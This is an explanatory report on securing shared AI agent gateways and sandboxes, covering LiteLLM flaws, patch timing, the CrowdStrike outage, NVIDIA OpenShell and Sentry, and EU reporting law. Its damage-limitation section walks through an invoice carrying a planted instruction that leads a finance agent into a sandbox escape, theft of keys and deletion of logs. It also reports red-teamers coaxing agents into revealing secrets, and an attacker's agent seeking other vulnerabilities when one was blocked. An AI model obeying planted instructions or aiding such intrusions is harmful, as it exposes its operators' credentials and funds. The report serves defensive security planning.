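Some evidence suggests that AI can find the kinds of flaw that matter most in a gateway. The dashboard lists a critical flaw in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let attackers bypass login and gain administrator permissions, and an access-control flaw in the code-hosting program Gitea. Reviewers of Chromium OS had missed most access-control flaws of this general type. But a few published successes can't show what share of such flaws the models find. Scanning source code also does little to check a guard model's judgement, which depends on its weights.

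If a gateway is open source, a company could use an AI model to scan the exact version it plans to install, without asking the supplier, for a few thousand dollars or less. Customers didn't have this option when review required a specialist. The company would still need someone who could tell real findings from false ones. And if 1,000 companies scanned the same gateway with the same model, its maintainers could receive 1,000 overlapping sets of reports but would have no more people to write the fixes.

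## Getting fixes to users without spreading bad updates

When a gateway's developers publish a fix, every company that runs the gateway stays vulnerable until it installs the new version. The fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. A company could avoid this delay by installing every update as soon as it appears, but in March 2026 it would have installed the poisoned LiteLLM versions that way.

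### From a published fix to a protected company

Someone at the company first has to notice the fix. Suppliers announce vulnerabilities in security advisories. Public databases copy these advisories, and scanning tools check them against the software a company runs. Many tools rely on the US National Vulnerability Database, whose staff add severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records.

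CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. Since 15 April 2026, the US National Vulnerability Database has given priority to adding details about vulnerabilities in critical software, vulnerabilities in software that the federal government uses, and those that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists as already exploited. It still lists other vulnerabilities, but doesn't schedule work to add their details. A company whose scanner needs those details may therefore get no alert about a gateway vulnerability until attacks have begun.

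The company then tests the new version, because an update can change how a gateway reads its rules or logs in to a service. For the finance agent, testers would check that it can still post invoices to the accounting service and still can't post them anywhere else. If the supplier has bundled the fix with new features, testers have more to check.

Users are often slow to install fixes, even when attacks are under way. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses more than a billion records from the security company Qualys on vulnerabilities that CISA lists as exploited. In 2025, 35% of vulnerable instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the vulnerability, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% had no near-term prospect of a fix.

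The median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days, while the number of instances grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached its limit, but Qualys sells software that automates patching, and some of the growth could come from Qualys scanning more computers. According to SecurityWeek, Verizon's report, which used the Qualys data, gives a median of 43 days for full patching, up from 32 the year before. This median is probably longer because an organisation has to fix every copy before it counts as fully patched.

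Some copies are inside other products, where the company can't replace them itself. For example, LiteLLM uses a web framework called Starlette. When Starlette's developers fix a flaw, LiteLLM's developers have to adopt the new version, then the makers of any product that includes LiteLLM have to adopt the new LiteLLM, and only then can their customers update. If each of these three steps takes nine days, customers are protected 27 days after the original fix.

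### Log4Shell

The best-known case of buried copies is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, which is an open-source library that Java programs use to record events. Attackers could send text that made Log4j fetch and run their code when it recorded the text. The vulnerability had a CVSS severity score of 10, and the feature that caused it had been in the public code since 2013.

An engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported the Log4j flaw in late November 2021. It became public on 9 December, and Log4j's developers released a fix at about the same time. Attackers made nearly a million attempts to exploit it in the first 72 hours, according to ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on*. The fix was incomplete, and the developers published three more versions by the end of the month, so companies that had updated promptly had to update again.

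The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, chose Log4Shell for its first investigation and consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals. Thousands of software packages included Log4j, so many companies had to search for it before they could fix anything. One federal department told the Board it had spent 33,000 hours responding. The Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected unpatched copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

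The damage was smaller than many people had feared. README's *‘Once-in-a-generation’ Log4j vulnerability could linger for a decade* reports that the Board said in July 2022 it knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through Log4j. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because many victims had no duty to report an attack.

Four years after Log4Shell was fixed, developers were still downloading vulnerable versions of Log4j. The security company Sonatype can count these downloads directly because it maintains Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages. Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025) reports about 300 million downloads of Log4j that year, of which 13%, or about 39 million, contained Log4Shell. According to SC Media, the share fell from 40% in 2022 to 13% in 2024, so it did not fall further in 2025. ITPro reports that the share ranged from 8% to 29% across ten large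 countries and was highest in India.

Sonatype's 13% is a share of downloads, although SC Media describes it as a share of active installations. An automated build may download the same old version every day, which inflates the count, while a server that has run a vulnerable copy since 2021 may not be counted at all.

People often use vulnerable components even though fixes are available. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* found that about 95% of the vulnerable components people downloaded had a safer version available, and only about 0.5% had no fix. Users with a vulnerable version of Log4j needed to know that they had the library and have someone replace it, and more reviewers of its code couldn't have helped them do that. A software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product, makes the library faster to find, but someone still has to update it.

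### How soon attacks follow disclosure

Google's security researchers found that in 2018 the first known attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the patch. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the first known attack came an average of one day before the patch in 2024 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a very different figure. It covers 495 vulnerabilities that the security company VulnCheck added to its own list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited in the first half of 2026. The median time from a CVE's publication to its addition to the list was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

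The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they cover different vulnerabilities and count from different events. An average is also sensitive to extreme cases. If attackers use one flaw 100 days before its patch and four others 10 days after theirs, the average is 12 days before the patch, while the median is 10 days after. The breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) is more useful to a company deciding how fast to update.

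| First known attack | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| By the day the CVE was published | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year later | 148 | 30% |

A company that installed every fix a month after publication would have patched about 61% of these vulnerabilities before the first known attack. Installing fixes within a day would have raised this to about 77%. The true figures are probably lower, since earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed.

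Most vulnerabilities never appear on such a list; the newly exploited ones amounted to 1.4% of the CVEs published in the same period. It's unclear whether early attacks are becoming more common. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed vulnerabilities with CVSS scores of 7 or more that attackers used in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. But Garrity found that the number attacked within 31 days of publication had stayed at about 200 per half-year since 2024.

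Security tools were among the products that attackers exploited fastest. Garrity attributes this to their wide deployment and extensive access, and a shared agent security layer has both. His list of exploited AI products includes gateways.

### Attacks on LiteLLM's ordinary vulnerabilities

In April 2026, a month after the poisoned releases, LiteLLM disclosed an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks users' keys. Anyone who could reach the gateway over a network could exploit the flaw without logging in, and the gateway's database could contain the keys to every AI provider behind it. LiteLLM learned of the flaw through its bug bounty and released a fix before disclosing the problem.

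The security company Sysdig recorded the first attempted attack, and Clark (2026) gives its precise date in *CVE-2026-42208*. The Hacker News (2026) gives the fix's release date, and OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) gives the date of the public CVE record.

| Event | Date and time (UTC) | Relative to the first known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version released | 19 April | About a week before |
| Advisory in LiteLLM's repository | 20 April, 21:14 | 5 days 7 hours before |
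| Advisory in GitHub's global database | 24 April, 16:17 | 36 hours before |
| First attempted attack | 26 April, 04:24 | – |
| CVE record published | 8 May, 03:38 | 12 days after |

The Hacker News gives 26 hours instead of 36, but it also gives 16:17 as the time of the attack, which is when the advisory entered the database.

A company that followed LiteLLM's repository had more than five days to update before the attack. One that waited for the global database had a day and a half, and one that waited for the CVE record was too late. This attack would count among the 23% that began on or before the day the CVE record was published, but users had been able to install a fix for a week, so some of the attacks in that 23% were preventable.

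The attacker went straight for the parts of the database that hold credentials and seemed to know how LiteLLM names them. Clark thinks the attacker had read LiteLLM's public code or had help from an AI model. Having the code public probably saved the attacker some work. Sysdig saw no sign that the attacker used any stolen keys, but Security.NL's *VS waarschuwt voor actief misbruik van SQL Injection-lek in LiteLLM* reports that CISA later confirmed attacks on the vulnerability.

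The SQL injection vulnerability affected LiteLLM versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. After the March attack, a cautious company might have pinned LiteLLM to version 1.82.6, the newest release that the project had checked against its public code and found clean. That version had the vulnerability. Pinning would have protected the company from another poisoned release, but it would also have prevented the company from getting the fix.

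Attackers used two more LiteLLM vulnerabilities that year. One let any user with a valid key run commands on the gateway's computer. LiteLLM disclosed it in April, and CISA confirmed attacks on 8 June, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). It had looked moderately urgent, but became much more so when researchers at Horizon3.ai found that a separate flaw in Starlette could remove the need for a key. Version 1.83.7 fixed both the SQL injection and this vulnerability, so a company that had updated in April was already safe from it.

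The other vulnerability let attackers bypass the login check for some tool connections. Corgea reports that CISA confirmed attacks on 2 September, after the vulnerability was disclosed in June. In mid-October, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported further flaws and told users to patch immediately.

CISA's dates show when the agency had evidence of attacks, but the attacks may have started long before. The 36-hour figure for the SQL injection is the only precise measurement among these cases, and it comes from one company's sensors.

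Automation lets attackers try many targets with little effort. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) describes an attacker who tried to break into more than 460 targets by automated and manual means, using an AI agent to help select them. When a target's restrictive settings blocked an attempt on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, the agent searched for other vulnerabilities to use.

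### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike's Falcon is closed-source security software that watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024, an update to it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, with no attacker involved. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

Part of Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends it small content files that describe new kinds of suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's own analysis, published in August 2024, explains what went wrong:

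1. Earlier that year, CrowdStrike had added a type of detection rule with 21 input fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values.
2. The first rules of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never needed the missing value, and tests didn't reveal the mismatch.
3. One of the new rules in July required a specific value in that field. CrowdStrike's checking program approved it because it also expected 21 values.
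4. Falcon tried to read the 21st value, went past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, but computers that had already crashed often crashed again each time they started, and many needed someone to delete the file by hand. Six days later, about 3% of the affected software was still offline.

Customers could choose to run an older version of Falcon, but that setting covered only the main software. Content files went to everyone at once, so a company that had deliberately stayed one version behind still received the faulty file.

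In a staged release, the supplier sends an update to a small group of computers, watches for problems and then sends it to more. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers and waited until it noticed the crashes, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged release for content files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

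Staging works best against faults that are easy to see. A poisoned gateway that secretly copies credentials may look healthy throughout the first stage. If a company has 40 copies of a gateway and they all hold the same keys, an attacker can steal those keys from the first copy that updates.

### How long to wait before installing

A company can also protect itself from bad releases by waiting. Let b be the probability that a release is bad, F(d) the share of bad releases that someone withdraws within d days, and a the daily probability that an attacker gets in through a flaw that the release fixes. When the probabilities are small and the two kinds of harm are equally costly, waiting d days is better than installing immediately if:

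b × F(d) > a × d

The left side is the chance of avoiding a bad release, and the right side is the added chance of an attack.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 releases is bad, and that suppliers or registries withdraw 90% of bad releases within a day, 95% within a week and 98% within a month. These figures are assumptions, but the faulty CrowdStrike file and the poisoned LiteLLM versions were withdrawn within three hours, while the xz backdoor lasted 34 days. Let a be 1 in 100,000 for a routine update and 1 in 100 for an urgent fix to a gateway that attackers can reach and are already targeting. The table gives the expected number of harmful events per 100,000 updates of each kind.

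| Delay | Bad releases installed | Attacks, routine update | Total, routine | Attacks, urgent fix | Total, urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 day | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 7 days | 5 | 7 | 12 | 6,800 | 6,800 |
| 30 days | 2 | 30 | 32 | 26,000 | 26,000 |

Waiting a day cuts the total by almost nine-tenths for routine updates but makes it ten times as high for urgent fixes. A company that applies the same rule to every update will either install malicious releases or leave known holes open. With these numbers, a one-day wait is worthwhile only if the daily chance of an attack is below about 1 in 1,100.

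Whether to wait a day or a week depends on how quickly people notice bad releases. If they caught only half within a day but still 95% within a week, the total for routine updates would be 51 with a one-day wait and 12 with a seven-day wait, so a week would be much better. Brian Fox of Sonatype similarly advises in Cloud Wars staying close to the newest version but not on it.

Even an urgent fix can go through a very short first stage. Waiting an hour adds about 42 attacks per 100,000 urgent fixes, so the wait is worthwhile if it reveals more than 42 of the 100 bad releases. An hour is long enough to notice a crash, but probably not a subtle backdoor.

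A temporary workaround can give companies more time to update. For the LiteLLM flaw that let users run commands, Help Net Security lists blocking the affected functions and limiting network access as alternatives for companies that couldn't update. If a workaround reduces the daily chance of an attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, waiting a day gives a total of 20, compared with 100 for installing at once.

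The company still has to recognise which fixes are urgent. Garrity reports that CISA's guidance calls for patching within as little as three days, depending on whether attacks have occurred, whether attackers can automate them, how much damage they could do and whether the system is exposed to the internet. The LiteLLM SQL injection needed no login and exposed valuable keys, so it was urgent before anyone attacked it. But the fix came out a day before the advisory, so at first it would have looked like a routine update. A rule that delays new versions therefore needs an exception that takes effect as soon as an advisory appears.

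Many companies neither install fixes promptly nor guard well against bad updates. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that organisations often leave some libraries outdated while installing new versions of software as soon as they come out. It also found that 87% of organisations had at least one exploitable vulnerability in their deployed services.

Waiting also helps only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime. Security firms can find recognisable malware by scanning a new package, even if every customer waits. But CrowdStrike's fault appeared only when computers loaded the file. If every customer had waited a day, just as many computers would have crashed a day later, unless CrowdStrike had first tried the file on some of its own computers.

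## Limiting the damage when a shared layer fails

Code review, attestations and timely updates make a company less likely to run a flawed security layer, but some flaws will get past all three. A company therefore has to plan for vulnerabilities it doesn't know about.

### Five measures against one unknown vulnerability

Suppose a company runs the finance agent and 19 other agents on one machine, each in its own copy of the same sandbox. An attacker who has found a vulnerability in the sandbox sends an invoice containing a planted instruction. The finance agent follows it, and the attacker's code escapes from the sandbox onto the machine, where it finds permanent keys for all 20 agents. The attacker copies the keys to an outside server, deletes the machine's logs and uses the accounting key to change suppliers' bank details.

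Narrow permissions limit what an attacker can do with a stolen key. If the finance agent's key allows it to create draft bills but not to approve payments or change bank details, the attacker can only add false drafts, which a person may reject. But someone has to work out what each agent needs and revise the permissions whenever the agent's task changes. Twenty agents that each use five services need 100 sets of permissions, and any set that is too narrow blocks legitimate work.

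The company can also keep its permanent keys on another machine, where a separate service issues tokens that expire after ten minutes. If each agent is working 5% of the time, the attacker finds one valid token on average instead of 20 keys. An attacker who stays on the machine can collect more tokens as agents start new tasks, so the main benefit comes after the company shuts the attacker out. The last stolen token then expires within ten minutes, whereas some credentials from the LiteLLM and Trivy attacks still worked nearly five months later. But every agent stops if the token service fails, and some outside services accept only permanent keys.

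The keys have to be outside both the agent and the security layer. OpenShell hides them from the agent, but an attacker who took over the supervisor inside the sandbox could still get them.

Default-deny networking blocks every connection that isn't on an approved list. A separate device, such as a firewall, has to enforce the list, because an attacker who has escaped the sandbox can bypass the sandbox's own controls. The attacker then can't send the keys directly to an unapproved server. A firewall that can't tell the agents apart has to allow every destination that any of them needs, so if 20 agents each need three different destinations, the attacker can reach all 60. Giving the finance agent its own machine would cut this to three, but the company would have to pay for it. Staff also have to approve each new destination before an agent can use it.

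Separate logging preserves evidence of the attack but doesn't stop it. The machine sends its records to a log server, where it can't change or delete them. After escaping, the attacker can send false records or none, but the earlier ones survive. The accounting service's own log also shows how the attacker used the key. The company can use these records to cancel the right bills and revoke the right keys. It has to pay for storage, protect logs that may contain confidential invoices, and have someone check them.

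If agents refuse to act when the layer is down, an attack or a faulty update that crashes it makes them stop instead of acting unchecked. This wouldn't affect this attacker, who leaves the sandbox running. If the layer is down 0.1% of the time, all 20 agents stop for about nine hours a year. Staff can process invoices by hand for that long, but an agent that schedules urgent hospital treatment would need a safe fallback.

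Even with all five measures, the attacker can read any invoices and other files on the machine, and may be able to send them out through an approved service.

### Measured effects and advice on principle

The best evidence on these measures for agents comes from NVIDIA's red team. Strict network rules forced the testers to do everything through the agent itself, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were also much harder to attack. But blocking the network didn't stop the testers from persuading agents to reveal secrets in the chat window.

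The testers published no figures, so a company can't tell what share of attacks network rules would stop. The argument for short-lived credentials, separate logs and refusing to act is strong but rests mostly on principle. For example, a thief can't use an expired token. How much loss these measures prevent depends on how long attackers go unnoticed and how they adapt, and there is no known published measurement of this for agents.

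Yang's experiment with fixed rules and AI judges gives better evidence for combining different kinds of checks, but its results may not apply to using two sandboxes together.

Researchers could test damage-limiting measures directly by putting a known vulnerability in a sandbox and giving several teams of attackers the same time to exploit it. They would add one measure at a time and compare how much money and data each team could take. The teams would need to know which measures were in place, because real attackers adjust to the defences they find. The researchers would also need to count how many legitimate tasks each measure stopped.

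### What makes a second layer independent

A second layer helps only if whatever defeated the first doesn't also defeat it. Earlier cases suggest five things to compare:

- **Code.** If both layers include the same library, one flaw can expose both. Thousands of products included Log4j.
- **Maintainers.** A malicious developer whom both projects trust, as xz Utils trusted Jia Tan, could put a backdoor in each.
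- **Build system.** Attackers who control a shared build tool can poison both releases. They used the Trivy scanner to reach several projects.
- **Credentials.** One stolen administrator account may be able to switch off both layers, much as one stolen token defeated both approvals for LiteLLM's October release.
- **Hardware.** An attacker who fully controls a machine can usually interfere with any security software running on it.

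The rules in the two layers also need to be checked separately. If an administrator adds the wrong destination to a list of approved destinations and copies that list into both products, both will allow the connection, however different their code is.

### NVIDIA Sentry beside OpenShell

NVIDIA Sentry is a monitor designed to keep working after an agent escapes from OpenShell. It runs on BlueField-4, a separate chip that processes network traffic. In NVIDIA's design for its Vera Rubin systems, this chip sits between an agent and its AI model, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). Hardwareluxx's German article *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA") explains that Sentry examines communication between agents, models and outside services. Sentry can block an agent's access or cut its connections when the agent breaks the operator's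 rules.

| What to compare | OpenShell and Sentry | Independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Main processor and BlueField-4 | Separate chips, but NVIDIA designs both in its own systems |
| Code | OpenShell relies on the Linux kernel; Sentry uses NVIDIA's DOCA software | Probably in large part, but confirming it would take a full list of components |
| Maintainers | NVIDIA leads the development of both | No |
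| Build system | NVIDIA releases both | Unclear |
| Credentials | The customer decides who administers each product | Only with separate accounts |

The separate chip is an advantage because, in the example, an attacker who takes over the main machine shouldn't be able to switch Sentry off. But a malicious NVIDIA employee, or an attacker inside the company's release systems, might be able to compromise both products.

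Sentry can be worth having despite this link. As an illustration, suppose flaws in OpenShell alone let attackers out of 1% of deployments a year, and a cause common to both NVIDIA products defeats them together in another 0.1%. If Sentry catches 90% of the ordinary escapes, the total falls from 1.1% to 0.2%. A somewhat weaker monitor from another company could do about as well if it had nothing in common with OpenShell. Catching 80% of all escapes would leave 0.22%, and catching 90% would leave 0.11%.

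NVIDIA (2026) says Sentry contains threats in milliseconds, but that speed helps only after Sentry has detected the threat. A false bill sent to the approved accounting service looks like ordinary work. If Sentry took ten minutes to detect it, the milliseconds needed to contain it would make no difference to the total response time. Hardwareluxx considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted behaviour, because this depends on how the operator configures it and what it classifies as a problem.

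Few OpenShell users are likely to have Sentry yet. Anyone can download OpenShell, which can also run on Arm and Intel processors. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Sentry is optional and uses BlueField-4, a chip that NVIDIA had said it expected to have only early availability in 2026. NVIDIA claimed in its October announcement that Sentry lets a system run up to 20% more agents, which could offset part of the hardware's cost.

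Scale AI, which builds AI systems for companies and governments, says it uses NVIDIA's reference design, but no known independent test shows how many escapes Sentry catches or how often it stops legitimate work.

### Two copies or two vendors

Running two copies of one product protects mainly against breakdowns, because an attacker who gets past the first copy can use the same method on the second. Products from different vendors give more protection, but how much more depends on the components they are built on.

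| Problem | Two copies of one product on separate machines | Two vendors' products on one Linux machine | Two vendors' products on separate machines with different operating systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down | One copy keeps working | Both stop | One product keeps working |
| One product has a vulnerability | Both copies are exposed | The other product helps unless the attacker takes over the machine | The other product still helps |
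| One product has a poisoned release | Both copies are exposed, unless they update at different times | The malicious code may take over the machine | The other product still helps |
| The Linux kernel has a vulnerability | Both copies are exposed if they use Linux | Both products are exposed | Only the product on Linux is exposed |
| Both have the same wrong rule | Both fail | Both fail | Both fail |

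The kernel matters because ordinary containers on one machine all share it, whichever company supplied their security software. *Cyber Resilience Act*, an article from the software company noze, mentions 432 CVEs for the Linux kernel in two days. Most of those probably wouldn't let an attacker escape from a sandbox, because the kernel's developers assign CVEs to a very wide range of fixes, but an attacker needs only one that would. A virtual machine gives an agent its own kernel, which helps, although Firecracker's virtual machines still depend on part of the host's Linux kernel.

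Other shared parts are harder to notice. Akamai's *Protecting AI Factories* describes a network security product that enforces its rules on NVIDIA's BlueField chips. A company that bought it alongside OpenShell and Sentry would have three products from two vendors, but a flaw in the chip could disable two of them. WWT, a company that installs such systems, reports that BlueField's network controls rely on standard control software from Open vSwitch, an open-source project that other networking products also use.

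Vendors can share developers too. Red Hat is a key contributor to OpenShell, according to Channel Post MEA's *Red Hat and NVIDIA Support a New Class of Autonomous Agents*. A company that paired OpenShell with a Red Hat product would therefore have two vendors, but not necessarily two separate groups of maintainers. A buyer should get a software bill of materials from each vendor, compare the two, and ask which hardware each product needs.

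### Who pays to look after shared components

Even a well-designed second layer will probably contain open-source components that somebody has to maintain. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same gateway, and a break-in would cost each of them $1 million. A $100,000 audit would lower each company's annual chance of a break-in from 1% to 0.9%. This would save each company an average of $1,000 a year, so none would pay for the audit alone. Together they would save $1 million a year, and each would pay $100 if they split the bill.

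Google and Microsoft provided $5 million in 2022 to start Alpha-Omega, a project that funds security work on widely used open-source software. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency spends public money on maintaining open-source components, including Log4j.

Insurers have a reason to contribute because hundreds of customers could file claims at once over a single flaw. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. They want insurers of AI agents to support similar safety research and to base prices partly on customers' safeguards.

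An audit finds flaws in one version of the software, but someone still has to fix them and check later versions. AI scans now produce findings faster than maintainers can fix them, so many projects would probably benefit more from funding for maintainers' time than from another list of vulnerabilities.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software on the EU market. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began as planned on 11 September 2026. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened the reporting platform the same day, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

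For now, only manufacturers have to report. These are broadly the companies or people who market a product under their own name, including suppliers based outside the EU. They must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notification for an incident.

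The reports go to a national incident response team and ENISA. Manufacturers also have to notify affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*.

Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a newly found vulnerability doesn't need a report if there is no evidence that attackers have used it. The 18 CVEs that NVIDIA disclosed in August would therefore not have required reports on their own. An attack on a supplier's channel for security updates counts as a severe incident, so the reporting rules are relevant to poisoned releases. A warning 24 hours later could limit further damage, but it would have come too late to prevent the first use of the credentials stolen in the October LiteLLM attack.

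Whether a free gateway or sandbox has a manufacturer depends on how its supplier makes money. The table follows guidance that the European Commission adopted on 27 July 2026, which Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises. The guidance isn't legally binding.

| How the supplier offers the software | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A company charges for it | Manufacturer, with reporting duties now |
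| A company gives away a version almost identical to one it sells | Steward's duties for the free version |
| A company gives it away and uses it to make money from other products | May be a manufacturer |
| An individual publishes a free version | Outside the Act |
| A supplier runs it on its own servers, and users only connect to it | Usually outside the Act |

NVIDIA gives OpenShell away but sells hardware to run it on, so it could count as OpenShell's manufacturer. No public ruling on this is known, and calling the software "alpha" wouldn't settle it. The text on EUR-Lex allows suppliers to release unfinished, noncompliant software only for a limited testing period and with a visible warning. A supplier that builds OpenShell into a finished product for customers is no longer just testing it.

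An open-source steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that provides sustained support for open software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities, according to Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024). They must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they take part in development, but only from 11 December 2027. Authorities can require a steward to correct its failings but can't impose the Act's administrative fines, according to Sorena's *FAQ item index*.

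Manufacturers will also have to exercise due diligence over the open-source components they use, even free ones (Springlex, 2024). They don't become responsible for each component's own compliance, but a flaw in one can make their product fail the requirements. *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (Springlex, 2024) allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes for assessing the security of open-source software. One assessment could then serve every manufacturer that uses the same gateway. The Act doesn't require manufacturers to share the cost of an audit, but it gives each of them a reason to want one. Financial support from manufacturers doesn't by itself turn a free project into a commercial product.
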